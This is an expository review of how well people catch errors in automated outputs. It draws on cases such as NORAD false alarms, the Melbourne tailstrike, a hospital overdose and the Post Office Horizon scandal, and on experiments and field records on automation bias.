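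The officers checked the warning against their sensors. Radar sites had detected no missiles, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes. The tape had entered the system at the computer, so the sensors were an independent check. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were low, which made some people skeptical from the start. Petrov did not have that reason for doubt, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before his alarm. Ten fighters still took off before NORAD dismissed the warning from the tape.

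On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* says that the screens showed 2 missiles, then 0, then 200, and that this revealed the alarm was false. The explanation makes sense, because a real attack could not have shrunk to nothing and grown again, but it is the website's own and not an official finding. According to the declassified record in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, however, commanders suspended the alert because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

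Three days later the computers generated almost the same data again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines, but that this time officers dealt with the warning without a missile threat conference. Their quicker response was reasonable because they had just seen a similar false alarm, but they would have had the same doubts about a real attack that day. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency" about such alerts.

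Officers at the warning centers also routinely dismissed real launches. They could quickly rule out most Soviet missile tests as threats because the tracks generally pointed in harmless directions, according to a 1980 background note in the National Security Archive. After the June alarms, NORAD made its independent channels more permanent. It switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command centers kept voice lines open to identify false displays quickly, according to a memo in the same archive. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, which GAO expected to keep test data out of the live system (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*).

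### A mistyped weight at Melbourne

On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 were preparing to fly 257 passengers from Melbourne to Dubai. The first officer entered the aircraft's weight into a laptop that calculates take-off speeds and engine settings, but he typed 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop gave correct results for the weight he entered, but the aircraft was 100 tonnes heavier and needed more thrust and higher speeds to lift off.

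The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) found that this crew could not have noticed the error from the numbers alone, because their take-off weights varied so much from flight to flight that the speeds did not look strange. The investigators note that many pilots have lost the ability to make this "reasonableness" check, especially those who fly several types of aircraft.

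The airline relied on comparisons between numbers instead. The aircraft's flight computer held the correct weight of 361.9 tonnes, to which the first officer had meant to add one tonne for late changes. The captain should have compared this weight aloud with the one in the laptop, but the pilots skipped this step, probably because other people were busy in the cockpit and the first officer was talking to air traffic control. Later the first officer read out 361.9 from the flight computer and then 326.9 from the flight plan, where he had copied the laptop's figure. He immediately corrected himself to 362.9. He thought he had miscopied the figure, so he changed it on paper but did not change the laptop's calculation.

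The crew had one more chance to catch the error, because both computers calculated the *green dot speed*, a reference speed that depends mainly on weight. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop had given 225. The procedure required the two to agree within 2 knots, but when the first officer read out 265, the captain confirmed it. The investigators suggest that he may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5. Neither speed looks wrong by itself, so the check depended on comparing the two numbers carefully.

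The crew were several minutes ahead of schedule and under no time pressure. On the runway they could not easily tell that the aircraft was accelerating too slowly, because normal acceleration varies between flights and no instrument showed how much acceleration they needed. When the first officer raised the nose, the tail hit the ground. The captain applied full thrust and the aircraft left the ground three seconds later, beyond the end of the runway, where it struck a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely. In 2004, wrong take-off settings had contributed to the crash of a cargo aircraft in Halifax, Canada, which killed all seven people on board.

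### Thirty-nine tablets

In July 2013 Brooke Levitt, a nurse at a San Francisco hospital, had to give 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra to Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old who had come in for a colonoscopy. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. When she scanned the bar code on the first tablet, the screen confirmed that 39 was the intended number. She gave Pablo the tablets, and hours later he had a major seizure, which he survived.

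The order should have been for one tablet. The ordering program had treated a dose in milligrams as milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied the dose by Pablo's weight, about 39 kilograms. The doctor and a pharmacist both approved the order despite alerts. According to Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book about the case, they saw that the numbers were right but missed that the unit was wrong (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, 2015). Wachter adds in *The Overdose* (2015) that alerts are so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them. A pharmacy robot then packed 38½ tablets in bar-coded wrappers.

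The bar code scan should not have reassured Levitt, because it compares the tablets with the order and would have confirmed 39 tablets whether or not the doctor had intended them. The scan can catch a wrong packet, and a nurse who has often seen it do that may come to treat it as a check on the dose as well.

Levitt also thought of an innocent explanation, that Pablo might be in a research program. This was conceivable because he had a rare genetic disease, as HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) notes. Her plausibility check had worked, but she did not follow it up, although asking a busy colleague would have taken only a few minutes.

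### Horizon

The British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches between 1999 and early 2002. Horizon sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office made the postmasters who ran the branches repay the supposed losses, and from 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), in the first volume of its report, concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and reports that about 10,000 people are currently eligible for compensation.

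Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they got the system. A single complaint was weak evidence, since a thief might also blame the computer, but similar complaints from many unconnected branches were much stronger evidence. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees knew about the errors or should have known, yet the Post Office kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry has not yet published its full evidence for this finding. Its chair wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion.

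The CCRC's *Post Office Horizon cases*, from the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice, explains that Horizon had no option for disputing a figure. Postmasters, who were best placed to doubt the figures, had to accept them before starting the next trading period, even when they knew the figures were wrong. They had no access to information about the software, and the paper trail that might have provided an independent check had gone.

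The Post Office could have checked how many people were being convicted over missing money. The journalist Mark Howarth and the statistician Sheila Bird argue in *Post Office scandal prosecutions data should have been a red flag*, published in Significance, that even a glance at the totals would have raised suspicion. They count 40 such convictions in 1997–99 and 129 in 2000–02, an increase far too large to be chance.

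Later figures do not show that jump. The Post Office executive Simon Recaldin (2024), in *Fifth Witness Statement of Simon Recaldin*, had warned that the earlier numbers for the two periods were not directly comparable. A common kind of benefit fraud, which usually left no money missing from the accounts, had been counted only in the later period. For the new statement, lawyers reclassified the old cases to find those that would have relied on Horizon data if the system had existed. On that basis, convictions rose only from 195 to 205. The table totals Recaldin's yearly prosecution figures, which are dated by when the Post Office opened the investigation.

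| Investigation opened | Comparable prosecutions | Those involving a shortfall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–99 | 210 | 69 | 33% |
| 2000–02 | 236 | 89 | 38% |
| 2003–05 | 216 | 112 | 52% |
| 2006–08 | 176 | 148 | 84% |
| 2009–11 | 145 | 127 | 88% |

Prosecutions had already risen before Horizon, from 26 in 1996 to 101 in 1999, and then stayed high, so a reviewer looking for a sudden change in the total after the rollout would have found none. The mix of cases changed over about ten years, as prosecutions over missing money more than doubled and the others almost disappeared. Recaldin sees a clear correlation with the use of Horizon but says that the data are not enough to establish why the numbers changed. The records from before 2003 have gaps, so some of the early rise may come from better record-keeping.

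Prosecutions were probably the wrong thing to count. The Post Office prosecuted at most about a hundred people a year in these categories, while it held thousands of others liable without taking them to court. A better test would have compared how often branches had shortfalls before and after they received Horizon. Since the rollout took more than two years, the Post Office could also have compared branches that had the system with branches still waiting for it.

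### The ozone hole

In 1984 a NASA team promptly investigated strange data from a satellite that measured the ozone layer, but a wrong measurement from a source it trusted delayed the team by months. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on the project, describe what happened in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

The software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height to convert the satellite's measurements of ultraviolet light into amounts of ozone. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick). The software could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them. The range came from past measurements and was not a physical limit. Scientists had no reason to expect much lower values, because their models predicted that total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade.

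In June 1984 the team processed the data for October 1983 and found many flags over Antarctica. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the data with ground measurements from the South Pole, the only station whose figures they had. The station had been reliable in the past, and it reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180.

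The station's readings were wrong because its staff had taken them at the wrong wavelengths, and the station later retracted them. In October 1984 the team received new data from the South Pole that confirmed the low satellite values. In December it submitted a summary for a conference the following August. But in May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their own discovery of the ozone loss.

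The South Pole station was an independent channel, but it had a fault of its own. The team had reason to suspect the satellite rather than the station, because the satellite's values contradicted all previous experience. But Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, points out that the satellite's values for the rest of the world were normal, which would be odd if the instrument had failed.

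A third source, the British station at Halley Bay in Antarctica, could have settled the question sooner. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to report ozone values of around 200 units there and ask whether satellites could confirm them. The letter went to a different NASA center from the satellite team's, and no record shows that anyone forwarded it. Halley Bay also did not send its data to the international archive that the team used. Schmidt therefore blames the delay more on poor communication between groups than on overconfidence in an algorithm.

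NASA's software never discarded low ozone values and only flagged those below 180 units, according to a reply from McPeters that Pukelsheim published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Pukelsheim was trying to trace the popular story that the software threw the low values away and nobody noticed them until Farman's paper appeared. McPeters said the story began when a colleague who had not been directly involved gave a wrong answer on television.

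McPeters was defending his own team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman says the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and no one was looking at it, though he adds that at least NASA had not deleted it. The conference summary supports McPeters on the main point, because the team submitted it months before Farman's paper came out. Still, the popular story has some basis, since the software could not produce usable values from the flagged data until the team added profiles for lower amounts of ozone. The team had kept the original measurements, so it could process them again.

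### What case reports cannot show

People write about cases like these because something dramatic happened. A nurse who questions 39 tablets and prevents an overdose seldom appears in a book, and neither does one who delays a correct dose by asking. Suppose nurses question 95 of 100 wrong doses and give the other five. Accident reports will describe the five nurses who did not ask, so a reader could easily conclude that nurses don't check.

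For the same reason, case reports don't show what share of errors the checks catch. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau cites two studies which found that serious take-off errors like the one at Melbourne had occurred at least once a year over two decades. Both studies covered only investigated or reported events, so the true number may be higher. They also don't show how many mistyped weights other crews caught before take-off. If crews caught 99 out of 100, the checks that failed at Melbourne were still good ones, but if they caught only half, the airline needed different checks.

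The outcome also affects how people judge the reasoning. If the odds were 50-50, Petrov could have reasoned the same way and been wrong, and writers would now cite his faith in American strategy as wishful thinking. At Melbourne, investigators could pick out 265 and 225 from all the numbers the crew had read to each other because they knew how the flight ended, but the captain had to listen without knowing which pair mattered.

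Finally, people may not remember accurately why they did something. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, so his reasons come from interviews he gave years later, including one with the BBC after thirty years, when he already knew he had been right. He may have weighted his reasons differently that night, or added some later. Flight recorders preserve more of what a crew did, but investigators still had to guess why the captain accepted 265 knots.

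The cases also support conflicting advice. Officers at NORAD compared a strange output with a second source, believed the second source and were right. The ozone team did the same and lost several months. How much a reviewer should trust a second source depends on how often each source is wrong, which these two cases don't show.

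## Experiments on whether people catch wrong outputs

In an experiment, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, usually because they made them wrong on purpose. They can therefore count how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs people reject, which accident reports can't show.

### Errors that fit the theme

Readers notice many false statements without trying to. In *You don't have to believe everything you read* (2009), Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann showed people sentences one word at a time and sometimes asked whether the latest word was spelled correctly. Although the task had nothing to do with whether the sentence was true, people were slower to confirm the spelling of a word that made it false, such as "edible" in "Soft soap is edible". They had evidently registered the falsehood, which made it harder to answer "yes". In other experiments in the paper, Richter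 and colleagues distracted people much as Gilbert had done, but they still rejected false statements on subjects they knew well.

Readers can miss an error if the wrong detail fits the topic. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. It depends on how well the wrong name fits. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon instead. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident. Survivors are alive, but people overlooked this more often when the accident was a plane crash than when it was a bicycle crash, presumably because survivors are a familiar part of stories about plane crashes.

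Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017) told graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors in questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students caught more errors in their own field but still missed some, even when bold type and underlining drew attention to the wrong word. They did not compare the word they had read with the fact they knew.

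### Automation bias and false alarms

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice.

In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professional pilots did no better in a related simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998). Those who received a false message about an engine fire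 shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed no fire.

Radiologists also miss wrong outputs. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy dropped less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

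Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice, whatever its source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI.

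People can also learn to ignore a system that is often wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people at a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were real. If people can't tell real alarms from false ones, someone who answers a quarter of the alarms will, on average, answer only a quarter of the real ones. For example, if a check flags 60% of wrong outputs and a quarter of its flags are correct, reviewers who behaved like these participants would act on only 15% of the wrong outputs.

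False alerts do not always lead people to ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of two aircraft coming too close. Although 45% of the alerts were false, controllers at centers with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring real ones or reacting to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were not relying on it to spot the danger.

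### Physicians with contrary evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether 105 physicians would stop trusting an AI after seeing its predictions fail. Each physician decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, so the classification was meaningless.

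The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average rating was 51 for the "low" group and 69.5 for the "high" group.

The physicians' own decisions may have caused the error. Because they treated nearly everyone in the "high" group, the average physician saw only about three untreated patients there, compared with about 13 in the "low" group. Three were too few to learn that a fifth of untreated patients in the "high" group recovered, so by following the AI's labels the physicians missed evidence that the labels were wrong. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people use a treatment where they expect it to work, which biases what they observe.

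Withholding the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The average physician therefore lost between six and seven recoveries in the "low" group, and between one and two in the "high" group. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. The physicians again trusted the classification and failed to realize that the drug was useless.

The experiment with an invented disease tested learning from results more than plausibility checking, since nobody has background knowledge about such a disease. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), participants could use their training. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal. An AI gave a recommendation for each, and the researchers told participants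 that it had been 96% accurate in validation. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, and five of the ten after that. It was wrong for all of the last ten, and for those the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

With the AI's help, participants judged 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but they would have got 90% right by copying it. They rejected about 10% of its correct recommendations if none of them caught its one error, and about 21% if all of them did. Their accuracy fell to 58% for the last ten recordings. The AI was wrong about all ten, and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have accepted 42% of its wrong recommendations.

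Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this procedure, called *cognitive forcing*, to help, but this group got only 52% of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so the group lost accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. These participants could hardly have overlooked the conflict, because they had just entered the opposite answer.

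Deferring to the AI in a single disagreement can be reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time unaided and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. They should disagree on only about two recordings in ten, but if the AI were always wrong, they would disagree on about eight. With an AI that is 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements would occur in only about one in 5,500 sets of ten. A physician who considers each recording separately may therefore defer every time without noticing that the disagreements are far too frequent.

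Most participants missed the pattern. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants in the group that answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a subtler or intermittent fault, or how much the mismatched pictures affected the fall in confidence.

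### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) separated noticing an error from deciding what to do about it. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

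The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with the AI's correct scores 10% of the time. However, they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their rating.

The experts were often right to leave their ratings unchanged, since the planted score was wrong and their own might not be. Doing so also limited the harm from missed errors. The experts failed to flag 56% of the planted errors, but they left at least 79% of their ratings unchanged. However, they also made little use of the AI's good scores. When the scores were the AI's own, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 points to 0.73, and some of that improvement may have come from rating the videos a second time.

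In this experiment, an expert's own rating stood unless the expert changed it. In many workplaces, though, the system's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, so a reviewer who notices an error and does nothing lets it through. Brooke Levitt noticed that 39 tablets seemed like a lot, but she did not question the order, so it stood.

Reviewers can also correct an error only partly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by having teachers in Greece review student work that came with a wrong mark, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part and that the suggested mark was always five. This was too low for a student with four of five answers right, who deserved eight, and too high for a student with one right, who deserved two.

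Goulas and colleagues then measured how far the teacher's revised mark was from the fair one. PsyPost reports that for harsh marks, the remaining gap was 22% larger when the original mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. For example, if the gap was one point after teachers corrected a colleague's mark, it was 1.22 points after they corrected an AI's. For generous marks, the label made no significant difference.

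The student work and the suggested mark were the same under both labels, so the label must have caused the larger gap. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, found that physicians followed wrong advice regardless of its supposed source. The teachers could also have worked out the fair mark by counting correct answers, so they did not need to rely on plausibility.

### Rejecting an accurate system

People also reject accurate outputs. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether ten written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were truthful. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw a score for each account from a supposed lie-detection program, ranging from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true), and then gave their own score on the same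 scale. The program was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

Participants with the accurate program would have done better by copying it. For a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false account, the program's scores ranked the two correctly 90% of the time, while the participants' scores did so 76% of the time. With the inaccurate program, the participants' result (57%) did not differ significantly from the program's (54%).

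Participants' answers were furthest from the program's most confident scores, especially when it classified an account as a lie. This is partly because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be far from a high-confidence score and close to a low-confidence one, whatever they think of the program. Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Participants could therefore have discounted the confidence levels without harm if they had kept the program's verdicts, but they often reversed those verdicts.

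One possible explanation is *truth-default theory*, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for suspicion, because lies are rare. If this were the only influence, participants would have moved every score toward "true". If they had only preferred the middle of the scale, they would have moved "lie" and "true" verdicts toward it by equal amounts. The table separates the two tendencies, assuming the program was equally confident in both kinds of verdict. Changes are in points on the 100-point scale, and a plus sign means a change toward "true".

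| Program's accuracy | Change after "lie" | Change after "true" | Pull toward the middle | Shift toward "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | +17.0 | −2.7 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| 54% | +21.8 | −7.8 | 14.8 | 7.0 |

The shift toward "true" was about seven points with either program, consistent with a general belief in honesty. The pull toward the middle was larger, and strongest for the inaccurate program. Belief in honesty cannot explain this pull, because people who expect the truth should readily accept a verdict of "true", but these participants adjusted such verdicts downward.

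A participant would also be justified in rejecting the accurate program's accusations only if they expected more than 89% of the accounts to be true. The program is 89% accurate, so a verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds of a lie by about eight. For a participant who thinks that 80% of such accounts are true, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 2:1, so they should still believe the accusation, though less firmly.

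Participants who thought they were better at the task than the program also departed further from its scores. Loconte and colleagues suggest that overconfidence contributed, since people usually detect lies about as well as by guessing. They also mention the social consequences of a false accusation, although one would have harmed nobody in this experiment. In an earlier study by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), a program alone was 69% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. People sometimes accept a program's accusations, however. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to do so if they had chosen to see the program's verdict than if they saw it without asking.

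### Which errors people catch

Larger errors are easier to catch. In the teaching-video study, experts flagged 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They therefore missed almost half of the four-point errors, the largest possible on that scale.

The direction of an error matters too, but not in the same way across three studies. Experts flagged 51% of the scores that were too generous to a video and 40% of those that were too harsh. With only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones, this difference may not be reliable. The Greek teachers also corrected less of a harsh error when they thought it came from an AI. But participants in the lie-detection study resisted the program most when it accused someone of lying. This may be because people see a low mark as a sign of high standards but want more evidence for such an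 accusation.

Doctors who review AI drafts seem to have trouble catching errors that fit the context. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, where doctors edited and signed documents that a language model had drafted for 58 children. The doctors removed 18 of 22 additions that the medical record did not support, but caught only six of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. For example, a doctor might write "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, after listening to a child's chest, and the model might expand it to "bowel sounds normal". Doctors examine both, so the wrong phrase looks plausible in a summary, just as Moses seems plausible to people asked how many animals of each kind he took on the ark, though it was Noah.

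The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so an edited document can still contain errors. However, the assessors rated no discrepancy in the trial's final records as seriously consequential. Doctors may have overlooked some wrong expansions because the errors made no practical difference.

Reviewers also need the right background knowledge. One of the teaching videos wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first rated the video, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. The AI correctly flagged the error, but a reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would have had to look it up to know whether the flag was right.

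A reviewer's mistaken belief can make a wrong output seem more plausible. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumor. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. The experimenters called this *false confirmation* and found that time pressure weakened it. A plausibility check based on the reviewer's own estimate can't catch such an error, because the output agrees with that estimate.

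People may check outputs less well after events have surprised them. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* summarizes three experiments by Domenico Di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo. When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss a contradictory AI suggestion as a malfunction. After an unexpected event, they tended to assume that the AI was right and tried to work out why. If they found no explanation, they were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway, particularly when it was clearly wrong or absurd. Large errors are therefore easier to catch only while reviewers trust their own understanding of the situation. Di Prisco and Dello Russo also point out that a system is more likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

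### Planted errors and real ones

The systems in these experiments were wrong much more often than most systems people use at work. The AI suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed the trust-building set and for half of the heart sounds. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis of planted errors in teaching videos were wrong. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI made its own errors and was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%.

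The chance that a flagged output is wrong depends on how often the system makes errors. In the teaching-video analysis, experts caught 44% of the wrong scores and flagged 10% of the correct ones, so a flagged score had a 59% chance of being wrong. If the AI had been wrong only 2.3% of the time and the experts had judged it equally well, that chance would have been about 9%. Reviewers who learned from experience that most of their flags were mistaken might reasonably start to doubt them.

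Reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target, as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers behave the same way, experiments with many planted errors will overestimate the share of errors they catch at work.

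The choice of errors can have the same effect. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that experts could not check from the video itself, so their 44% does not include errors like the one about meiosis. Conversely, a researcher who plants only subtle errors will underestimate how many errors people usually catch.

In the lung pathology trial, 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten wrong predictions. This seems much better than the mammogram results, but the pathologists may also have accepted some of the other 90%. Accepting a wrong prediction doesn't reduce a pathologist's accuracy if they would have made the same mistake without the AI.

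The experiments also left out many of the conditions reviewers work under. Gaube and colleagues note that the physicians in their study saw only eight cases in a web-based task, which could not reproduce the risks of real decisions or the conversations physicians have about patients. Participants who judged heart sounds could not examine the patient. A doctor at work could examine the patient or ask a colleague, and would be responsible for the result, but would also be busier and more tired. Someone who has used an accurate system for months may trust it more than participants do after an hour, and may have lost some of the skill needed to check it.

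## Records of officials overriding risk scores and recommendations

Agencies and employers often keep records of what a system recommended and what their staff then decided. These records cover decisions with real consequences, made by trained people using systems whose errors and error rates are not set by an experimenter. Some contain tens of thousands of decisions, far more than most experiments.

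The main difficulty is that the records usually show only what happened under the option the official chose. Suppose a program recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 and jails 20. If any of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new crime, the court will probably find out. Nobody can observe what the 20 in jail would have done if released, so nobody can count how many of those overrides were mistakes. If the judge releases someone whom the program recommended detaining, the result is visible. An analyst who counts only visible outcomes will therefore notice overrides that were too lenient and miss those that were too harsh.

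### A hotline with wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Hotline workers decide whether to send someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records of earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health. The program scores each child's risk of removal from home and of another report to the hotline, and displays the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it labels the case "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

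For about two and a half years, many of the scores were wrong because the program's database queries sometimes returned zero for items that were not zero. A family with a long history could look like one with a short history. The county later recalculated the scores from correct data, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

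The workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones, although the workers had never seen the corrected scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and about 30% if it was correct or too high. The findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

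Workers also seemed to resist some wrong warnings. They investigated 66% of all cases that the program labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labeled wrongly.

In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalyzed the records, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Of 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most of the errors were small. The program left the mandatory label off 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, but wrongly added it to 41. The records are therefore much better evidence about missing warnings than about false ones. With 41 cases, a figure such as 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the apparent resistance to wrong labels could be chance. In the reanalysis, workers investigated the wrongly labeled cases more often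 than similar cases without a label, and those investigations led to services for the family less often. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but together they are weak evidence of some automation bias.

The reanalysis also found that, among cases with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. This is odd, because workers who trusted the display would have investigated these cases less often, and workers who fully corrected for the fault would have investigated both groups equally often. Fogliato and colleagues explain that the fault did not affect families at random. The affected families seem to have been at higher risk than even their corrected scores indicated, since the odds that an investigation led to services or reopened an old case were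 about 2.8 times as high for them. The study can therefore show that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but not that the wrong scores had no effect. Low scores may have led workers to close some dangerous cases, and these families' extra risk could hide this effect in the averages.

### What the workers knew

The workers had listened to the caller and could look up the family in the county's records. These records were an independent check on the program because the data was correct and the fault was in its queries.

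A worker who saw a score of 4 for a family with a long history might have done a plausibility check and ignored the score, thinking that such a family could not score so low. Another worker would have made the same decision after forming an opinion from the call and the records and giving the score little weight, without noticing anything strange about it.

The workers probably gave the scores little weight more often than they noticed that scores were wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that they did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. If many of them had noticed that the scores did not fit the families' histories, someone would probably have reported it sooner. The paper also found that the score had only a small influence when cases were otherwise similar. For experienced workers, each extra point was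 associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of an investigation, so at that rate a score five points too low would reduce the chance by only about four percentage points.

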